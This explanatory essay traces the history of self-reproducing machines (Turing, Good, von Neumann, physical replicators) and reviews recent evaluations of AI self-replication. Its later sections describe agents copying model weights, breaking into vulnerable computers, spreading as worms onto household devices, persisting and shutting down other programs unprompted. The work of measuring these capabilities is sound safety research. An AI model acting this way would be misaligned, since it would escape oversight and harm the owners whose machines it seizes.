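# Machines That Copy Themselves and Work Without Rest on Science: Whether They Are Possible and What Would Follow

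## What is the question, and who first asked it?

A general learning machine is a machine that can learn to do most intellectual work, whereas an ordinary program does only the task its builders had in mind. People who write about such machines usually also describe them as copying themselves, improving with practice, working without sleep, and making their own discoveries. Around 1950, when a computer filled a room and did little besides arithmetic, mathematicians began to ask what would follow from such a machine. For most of the time since then, nobody could test their answers, but engineers can now test some of them.

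The idea combines five abilities. Breadth means giving competent advice in any profession, from law to metallurgy. Self-copying means that the machine can produce a working duplicate of itself. Learning on the job, or continual learning, means that the machine keeps improving from experience after it has been put to work, without losing the abilities it already had. Uninterrupted work means keeping at a problem day and night. A machine that loses track of the problem after an hour gains nothing by running for the rest of the day. Original science means discovering something that nobody knew.

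Several of these abilities are familiar on their own. Computer viruses were copying themselves in the 1980s, an encyclopaedia covers many subjects, and a refrigerator runs all night. The abilities matter more together because they multiply one another. A full-time researcher works about 1,900 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so one tireless machine of equal skill and speed does the work of roughly four and a half people. A thousand copies do the work of about 4,600 people, the size of a large research institute, and can be set up in an afternoon. If the copies can pool what they learn, what one learns on Monday is available to all of them on Tuesday, while human apprentices each spend years acquiring the same skill. Their breadth lets them all switch from cancer research to battery research. If they can do original science, they can also work out how to build better machines, and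 so improve themselves.

A weak factor limits the others in the same way. A thousand tireless copies with no new ideas will produce a lot of routine work. Copies also share faults, so all thousand will have the same blind spots.

### Models, weights and chips

In present-day AI, a model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers inside the function are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights. Developers run the model on examples or problems, and a program measures how far each output falls short and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have done better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can do things that nobody programmed it to do.

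Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, which is why learning on the job is a separate problem. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that pursues a task over many steps. Training and inference both depend on AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time.

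### Copying, manufacturing and redesigning

"Replication" can mean three different things, and arguments about machines that reproduce often slide from one to another.

Copying software means duplicating the file of weights and starting the model on another computer. This is quick and the file costs almost nothing, but the chip that runs the new copy costs money. If a thousand computers are already busy, running twice as many copies on them will not double the work they do.

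Manufacturing hardware means making chips, robots, power supplies and the factories that produce them, which takes ore, energy and time. John von Neumann had this kind of copying in mind in his theory of self-reproducing machines, from the late 1940s, although he worked it out in the abstract.

Designing an improved successor is different again, because the successor is valuable only for the ways it differs from its parent. Designing one takes research and, for a modern model, a new training run that may occupy a large data centre for months.

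Any of the three can happen without the others. A company that starts ten thousand instances of a model has copied software, but people decide to do it and pay for it. Robots that assembled identical robots would multiply without getting cleverer. A single machine could design a better one and never copy itself. The usual mistake is to expect the consequences of building factories or inventing better minds to arrive as fast as a file can be copied. A population of programs can double in minutes while there are spare chips to run it, but after that it grows only as fast as manufacturers make more chips.

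### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of computing, raised the question in his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He expected that machines would soon outstrip people once they had begun to think. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed most of its machinery.

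Turing's reasons concern durability and communication. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, emphasised machines that design machines. He lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture the following June. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959) is mostly about networks of artificial neurons and what it means for a machine to learn. Good's definition of learning, which is still useful, is that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He added that the method of changing the procedure is itself a procedure, which experience can improve in turn, and so on.

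Near the end of his talk, Good argued that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of, say, $100 million, its owners can set it to designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he said. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good gave no rate for the explosion. Ray Solomonoff tried to put one into equations in 1985.

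Good thought a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. He also thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to the critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. The transition did turn out to be long, since programs that translated, played chess and answered questions were useful for years before any of them could contribute much to designing its successor.

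Good gave the fullest version of the scheme in his essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of what he, as general editor, called partly-baked ideas. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form, so Good reckoned that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. Machines could take on all its hardest problems, medicine would make great advances from month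 to month, and the human researchers "might have to take a back seat".

Developers of language models started from an immense stock of human writing, so they did not have to begin with the lizard. Good was more perceptive on some other points. He saw that machines in close enough communication could act as one, so that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several", a puzzle that now arises whenever many copies of a model work on the same job. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine merging at a summit conference. He considered a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement, and answered that its owners could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

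He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, 20 years after the IBM lecture and the same date as his central estimate there. Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. In case it did, he offered a fallback prediction that machines would merely be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by gifted human standards. This describes the chatbots of the early 2020s very well.

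The essay ends with a bracketed objection signed "A. Ed.", for the anthology's associate editor, Alan James Mayne. Mayne wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. He added that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields, because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

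Mayne's example of an intractable field was psychical research, which had made no decisive progress in decades, but a field can also stand still because there is nothing in it to find. The same book contains a much better example, a short note by the Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Littlewood wrote that he believed it was false. People who knew the problem in relation to electronic calculation had agreed with him that the odds against finding a counterexample in a lifetime's computing were millions to one. "It looks then as if we might never know," he concluded. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just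 solved math's most famous problem* (2026), runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

That is a strong answer to Mayne on intractability, at least within mathematics. It does not answer the point about experience, because a mathematical proof can be put into machine language without loss, but it may not be possible to do the same with a chemist's sense that a reaction looks wrong. Good's IBM lecture suggests a partial reply. Good recalled that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent person, could not put into words what he was doing. Nobody has to spell out a skill for a machine that learns, provided that it gets the practice. Mayne's objection is therefore strongest where a machine cannot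 get the practice because it lacks the body or laboratory bench that the experience requires.

Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

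The definition sets a very high bar, and its condition about docility is important, though it appears only in a subordinate clause. Good took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably buy ultraintelligence. Another reply is that the usual method takes about twenty-five years to produce each trained scientist, while a trained model can be copied in minutes, given a computer to run the copy on.

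This time Good gave a looser date, judging it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He expected it to rely on a very large artificial neural network, do many things in parallel, learn by reward and punishment much as a child does, and handle ordinary language easily.

### Los Alamos, 1972

Donald Conant brought the idea into a government laboratory. His report *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence* (1972), from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, urged a major national effort and listed the possible benefits to the country. Better defence systems against enemy attack come first among the long-term benefits, ahead of controlled nuclear fusion. The nearer-term benefits include unmanned space missions, because the radio link to a distant planet carries so little data that a probe should decide for itself which observations are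 worth sending. Conant expected a high-level machine to speed up almost any field of research.

Conant's account of self-improvement is more concrete than Good's. The program copies one of its own subroutines to another part of memory, examines and modifies the copy, and then replaces the original with it. Teachers would explain to the machine the theory behind its own program and let it inspect everything except the segments that contain its goals. Conant did not explain how anyone would keep the machine out of those segments while it rewrote the rest.

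He also saw why tireless work is not enough. Suppose a machine studies objects with ten yes-or-no properties. The properties combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A rule for sorting the objects may include or exclude each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. A computer that performed a hundred million operations a second for 30 billion years would complete about 10²⁶ operations, far too few to test every rule. Discovery therefore depends on good heuristics, strategies that often find a short cut but sometimes fail.

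Conant cited a survey in which 35 of 42 people in artificial-intelligence research expected a machine roughly as intelligent as an adult human in 10 to 100 years, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

By December 2026, Good's description of the machine has largely come true, including the neural network and the fluent use of language. People now give machines some of the hardest problems in mathematics. His dates were decades too early. No machine yet far surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, and most people still have to work.

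## How can a machine make a complete copy of itself?

A machine that builds things from plans seems unable to make a complete copy of itself, because it would need a complete plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

John von Neumann took a different approach to the difficulty in a September 1948 talk, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann 1951). Plants and animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution the offspring have become more complicated. But an automaton, meaning any machine that follows fixed rules, can make another only if it contains a full description of that other machine and the equipment to read the description and build from it. The maker should therefore always be more complicated than what it makes, and each generation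 of machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann resolved this conflict by designing, on paper, a machine that copies itself.

### A description with two uses

The machine floats in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has three units. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine, collects the parts and assembles that machine. The copier, B, duplicates any description without needing to interpret it, much as an office machine reads one punched tape and punches another. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

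Call the three units together D, and write a description of D, called I. With I in place, the machine works like this:

1. C starts A, which reads I as instructions and builds a second D. The new D has an empty slot where a description should go.
2. C starts B, which copies I mark for mark.
3. C puts the copy into the slot and cuts the new machine loose.

There are now two machines, each consisting of D and I, and either can repeat the process. The description I covers only D, so it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The copier gives the new machine its own I by duplicating the original. The procedure is not circular either, because an engineer can design D to work with any description before anybody writes I.

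Five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann pointed out that the description does roughly the job of a gene, and that the copier does the job of duplicating the genetic material. Cells work this way. Some enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it encodes, while other molecules read it to make proteins.

A machine could also inspect itself instead of using a stored description. This is harder because its parts connect in every direction, so it can easily lose track of which ones it has recorded, whereas a tape has a beginning and an end. Richard Laing later worked out self-inspection schemes in which a machine has two halves that each examine and rebuild the other (Freitas and Zachary, 1981).

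Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail before he died in 1957. It runs on a grid of squares, each of which changes depending on the state of its neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, the machine and its tape fill about 200,000 squares, far more than any computer of the time could handle. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) describes the first working implementation, with some simplifications. The design therefore works in simulation, where construction uses no fuel and nothing wears out.

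### A program that prints itself

The same trick fits into one line of Python, a common programming language. This version comes from a set of study notes, *Kleene's Recursion Theorem*:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the program stores a piece of text under the name s. The second half prints that text, replacing `%r` with a copy of the text in quotation marks and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output matches the original line character for character, although the program never opens its own file. An English equivalent is the instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the same instruction.

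In both cases, one piece of text serves first as a template and then as material to insert. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of a nearly identical program to von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller.

Stephen Kleene, an American logician, had proved something much more general in 1938. Keller (2010) explains informally in *The Recursion Theorem* that a program can have access to its own code. If a program could do some job when given its own source code, such as printing the code, counting its letters or running an altered version of it, Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program can do that job without being given the code. More exactly, if f is any computable rule that turns one program into another, there is a program e such that e and f(e) behave identically on every input. For the self-printing program,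 f turns a program x into the program "print x", so e behaves like "print e" and prints its own code.

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that Kleene's proof takes two lines. He uses the theorem to show that there is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that starts with a blank tape and writes out its own description. This resolves the paradox logically, but a program that has its own code may still be unable to work out what the code does or how to improve it.

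### The level below which machines only build simpler ones

Von Neumann kept part of the argument that a maker must be more complicated than its product. He claimed that it holds below some minimum level of complication, as with a machine tool, which is more complicated than the parts it makes. Above that level, he claimed, machines can build their equals or even their superiors. Zhang and colleagues quote a passage from his 1949 lectures in which he said that the process could then become "explosive". Good used the same image at IBM nine years later.

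The claim is hard to test because von Neumann had no measure of complication. He described it loosely as the difficulty of the things a machine can do, and guessed that the minimum would be millions of parts. The claim also needs a qualification, because some very simple things, such as crystals, copy themselves. Pesavento credits Christopher Langton with showing that a pattern on a grid can reproduce without being able to build anything else. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann knew copying alone was easy and was looking for the least complexity at which machines could evolve.

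His design can evolve. If the description also covers an extra device, F, the machine builds F along with each copy of itself. A random error in the description of F gives the offspring a different F, and they pass the difference on. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Machines above the threshold can therefore improve over generations, though most random changes still do harm.

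Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had taken part in the 1948 discussion, saw a way to rely less on chance. His September 1952 talk in New York, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, was mostly about machines that learn the rules of chess by playing. Near the end, McCulloch (1952) restated von Neumann's machine as a general-purpose computer joined to an assembler and a tape duplicator. He added that because such a machine is "inherently capable of learning", it could make others that were better adapted to their environment, or that changed as the environment did.

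McCulloch wrote only one sentence about the idea and did not explain how what a machine had learned would get into the description it passed on. For an AI model, part of the answer is easy, since a copy of the weights includes everything that training put into them. Deciding which further change would make a better machine is much harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can tell whether a change to a program's own code will improve it, although a designer can test particular changes and keep the ones that work. McCulloch also did not describe the feedback that Good did, because a machine better suited to its surroundings need not be better at designing machines.

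### Copying the file and copying the computer

A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills a file of one terabyte, or a million million bytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is modest for a data centre, transfers that file in about 13 minutes.

In von Neumann's terms, this file is only the description. The operating system that duplicates files is the copier, and the chips that load and run them are the constructor. A model therefore copies itself roughly as a virus does, using machinery that something else has built. Developers and outside evaluators now test whether an AI agent can get hold of that machinery without help.

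Copying the computer too would take mines, refineries, power stations, a chip plant and all the machines inside the chip plant. Chips are an especially hard case. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes an engineer named Friedman, who observed that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product. At one chip a minute, the machine would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, which is several tons, and it would still not have made a second machine.

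### Closure

Engineers describe how far a physical system can copy itself by its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. Freitas and Merkle also include information, because something has to direct the work. They distinguish between a factory that cannot make some kind of part at all, one that cannot make enough of it, and one that cannot make it fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that full closure includes the tools that make the parts.

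Full closure is possible, since the factories of the United States can together make everything in a factory. But that system is enormous and includes millions of people. Freitas and Merkle also cite Henry Ford's River Rouge works outside Detroit, where iron ore, coal and rubber came in at one end and finished cars left at the other. This is weaker evidence, because the plant made cars rather than a copy of itself. For closure of information, they cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without human direction, though always on computers that people have built.

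Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, and some of those need further machines. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts is finite if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to make it. If that average is r, a design that starts with 1,000 parts ends with 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …), which equals 1,000/(1 − r). That is 2,000 parts if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without limit.

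A 100-tonne machine with 95% closure by weight needs 5 tonnes of imported parts for each copy, so 1,000 copies need 5,000 tonnes. At 99% closure they would need 1,000 tonnes. Freitas and Merkle report estimates of 90 to 96% closure for some proposed factories in space, none of which was meant to replicate. Measuring closure by weight can make a design look more self-sufficient than it is, because the missing few per cent are usually the hardest parts to make. A machine that made 99% of its own weight but no chips would produce copies that could not work until chips were delivered. Engineers call the parts that must be imported "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that people must eat because their bodies cannot make it. Typical examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

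### How fast the copies multiply

If there are N₀ machines at the start and the population doubles in a time T, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A population that starts with one machine and doubles every year reaches 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after ten years, and half of those machines are built in the final year. At 95% closure, those last 512 copies would need 2,560 tonnes of imports. If the supplier can ship only 500 tonnes a year, the population can grow by at most 100 machines a year, however quickly the machines can build. With incomplete closure, the population can therefore keep doubling only if the ordinary industry that supplies it grows too.

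Published growth figures for replicators differ, partly because they come from different formulas. Freitas and Zachary, in their study of an automated factory for the Moon, allow the first year for setting up, which leaves 512 machines after ten years. If all the machines instead work together on one copy at a time, each new machine can start helping sooner, and their formula gives about 12,000. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA study, uses e^(t/T), which gives about 22,000. The higher figures are optimistic because they assume that thousands of machines can share a single construction job without getting in one another's way.

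A doubling time can also be too long to be useful. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would build copies of itself from air, water, soil and sunlight. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Moore observed that it would have to double faster than money does at compound interest. At 5% interest, money doubles in about 14 years.

No population of machines can keep doubling indefinitely. If 100-tonne machines doubled in number every year, they would outweigh the Earth in 66 years, so something has to stop them much earlier. They may run out of an ore, energy or imported parts, or they may break down as fast as new ones are built. They can also run out of room. If only the machines at the edge of a crowd have free ground to build on, the population grows with the square of the time instead of doubling. In three dimensions, the speed at which machines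 can spread limits their number to growth with the cube of the time. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* finds that this limit hardly matters on the surface of a planet, because machines that take a year to replicate need to advance only a few metres an hour, even late in the process.

Software runs out of spare chips much sooner. If a model takes 13 minutes to copy itself and 10,000 idle computers can run it, the copies fill them all after 14 doublings, or about three hours.

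### The replicators that people have built

In 1957, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described one of the first physical replicators, which consists of two kinds of wooden block in a narrow channel. Shaking the channel knocks loose blocks together, but they never join unless a hooked pair is already among them. The pair tilts the blocks that hit it so that they hook together in the same way. The blocks can join in two orders, and each kind of pair produces only its own kind.

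A year later Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, did something similar with a model railway. Two kinds of car circulate on the track. A pair parked on a siding senses passing cars and switches the points to send one of each kind onto the next siding, where they form a second pair. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the train does not copy its own description, because each front car already carries the assembly instructions. Jacobson remarked that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, the reverse of living things.

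Neither device makes any of its parts, and both get their energy from outside, so their closure is close to zero. In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a more capable machine, a small robot made of motorised cubes. It could assemble a second robot, but the researchers had to supply the cubes. The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in the same year, prints many of its own plastic parts from raw plastic, but its owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new printer by hand.

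*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* lists milestones for judging these machines. The first is a system that duplicates itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, and Penrose, Jacobson and Lipson got this far. A later milestone is duplication from feedstock such as metal bar or plastic, which the RepRap partly does. Duplication from raw materials alone comes after that, and nobody has achieved it with a machine. Moore thought in 1956 that his artificial plant might take five to ten years and $50 million to $70 million if all went well.

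Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is working towards a machine for the Moon that would make most of its own parts, including the metal ones. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* reports that the electronics, motors and sensors may at first have to come from Earth, and that a fully autonomous version would need considerable advances in artificial intelligence. A general learning machine could provide the intelligence needed to direct the work, but it would still need chips sent from Earth.

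## Can today's AI systems copy themselves without help?

Some can, if somebody has put a suitable, poorly protected computer within reach. In published tests, AI agents have installed working models on other machines with no human help along the way, and a few of the copies have made further copies. In none of these tests did an AI system carry out the whole copying process against ordinary defences, then pay for its own computers and stay out of human control.

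A program can run on chips that already exist, so the difficulty is getting and keeping access to them. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself and also obtains and keeps its own computing resources without human help.

### What a system would need

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *RepliBench*, divides the job into four parts:

1. The system has to get hold of its own weights. This is easy for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A closed model's weights stay on its company's guarded servers, so the model would have to steal them.
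2. It has to install itself on another computer. That means moving a very large file, finding software that suits the machine's chips, and getting the model to run.
3. It has to obtain money or computing power.
4. It has to persist, which means keeping its access and evading human control for a long time.

A system that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need money, but it has a harder time keeping itself running, because the owners may notice and take their machines back.

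It also matters whether the system copies its model's weights or only the software around them. Besides its model, an agent has instructions and a harness, an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to its tools and brings back the results. The harness and instructions are a few small files, which an agent that can type commands can copy quickly. But if the model is closed, the copy has to send every question to the company's servers, as the original does. A copy needs its own weights to keep running without the company. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) concentrated on open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They point out that if OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, an agent that relied on it and the agent's copy would both stop.

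### The Fudan experiments

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan and colleagues work, had reported that two open-weight models could set up running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study, criticised gaps in the study's statistics. It also noted that both models were weaker than the best models of the time, so the task evidently did not require great intelligence.

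The 2025 study was much larger. The researchers connected each of 32 models to the same agent software and told each system to copy itself to another machine, without saying how. Each system had ten trials. A trial succeeded only if both the model and the agent software were running on the new machine and responded to messages, and the copy could work without the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer.

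Larger models succeeded more often, from 10% of trials at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion. No model scoring below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. The success rates are imprecise because each comes from only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Some systems also succeeded in a harder version of the test, in which the target machine lacked software, disk space or full network access. Some shut down other programs that were in the way, without being told to.

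OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on separate parts of the job and concluded that the models could do few of them. Pan and colleagues replied that a model may fail with one harness and succeed with another, and that the companies had not described their harnesses well enough for anyone to repeat the tests. But the Fudan task was also fairly easy. The system had access to the weights and to a simulated target machine, and nobody was trying to stop it. Hobbyists install open-weight models by following published instructions. The study therefore shows that many models can do the second of the institute's four parts under good conditions, but it provides little evidence about the other three.

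### Testing the parts separately

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench for the AI Security Institute to cover all four parts. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers. In another, it has to extract model weights from a server with security measures of varying strength. Others involve faking an identity document to pass a simple check, or making copies across a network, with each copy able to make more. The researchers used imitation versions of outside services where they could, and kept everything in a closed environment.

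In the results published in 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest version of each. The scoring is lenient, because an agent gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would get credit about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, though the institute expected that to change as image generators improved. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

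RepliBench provides stronger evidence when it shows that an agent cannot replicate than when it suggests that one can. An agent that cannot do one of the necessary parts probably cannot replicate on its own, but an agent that can do every part separately may still fail to do them in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. A real agent could sometimes try again, but a failed attempt can also alert the people whose computers it is trying to enter.

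The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows a steep rise in success rates. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. Models were still weakest at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access. The apparent conflict with the Fudan result reflects a difference in tasks. Pan and colleagues asked for one copy on one machine, while the institute also tested whether copies could spread through a network and stay there. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

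### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a second computer and set up a model and its harness there. That computer had one common, easily exploited security flaw and no other defences. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a request.

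The rates below leave out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Refusals / all runs | Working copies / other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 / 124 | 9 / 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 / 59 | 16 / 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 36 | 2 / 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 / 40 | 29 / 36 (81%) |
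| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 / 50 | 0 / 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 / 82 | 12 / 36 (33%) |

The 81% is how often Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a vulnerable computer and installed a different model on it, not how often it copied itself. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers left the weights of an open model on the first computer for them to copy. To copy itself, Opus would first have had to steal its weights from Anthropic. The two Qwen models did copy themselves.

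Leaving out refusals is reasonable when the aim is to measure ability. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Either way, the improvement between generations is large. Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart.

Breaking in was often easier than making a copy. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but in most of those runs the helper agent it started never found the model files it was supposed to copy. One of the smaller Qwen models got control in 36% of runs but never produced a working copy.

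Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. Starting from a successful copy, Qwen3.5-122B made a second one in 9% of runs, and a third in 6%. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new round. When the agent had to start the next round itself, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

For their last demonstration, the researchers rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second computer, that copy made another on the third, and the third made one on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. It is the clearest case so far of an AI system reproducing over several generations, with each copy carrying its own weights. But the researchers had prepared every machine with a known kind of flaw and a powerful AI chip, and had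 arranged for each copy to find the next target. The copies did not have to search for suitable computers or keep control of them if the owners objected.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) tested a larger network. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The team came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, as Clark reported in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research. They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, five of which stood for computers with AI chips. In the main experiments, a shared pool of chips ran the model for every copy of the worm, so the worm did not have to install a model for itself. The team tested that ability separately on machines with real chips, and the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself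 in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Televisions and ovens

Data-centre chips are expensive, and their owners have good reason to watch them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread without these chips, by copying themselves across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Their evidence comes from several separate experiments, none of which shows a small model carrying out the whole process.

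In one experiment with unfamiliar hardware, a small model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of machine. A model can read error messages and try something else, whereas an ordinary worm has to carry instructions for each kind of device.

In another experiment, researchers tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model at all. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to get onto its next device would take three days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported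 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that the researchers set up the network by hand.

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, an agent had to spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

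The small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, even though their weights did not change. Nolan reports that success at setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central computer to switch off. It would also have little computing power. According to 华尔街见闻, they calculate that a network of two million hijacked devices, about the size that a real criminal network called Kimwolf reached, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model at once. Together, the copies would produce about as much text as 40 high-end data-centre chips, which is useful to a criminal but tiny compared with the output of a large data centre.

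The "months away" claim rests on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call that date a rough estimate. They think small self-copying models may be possible soon after.

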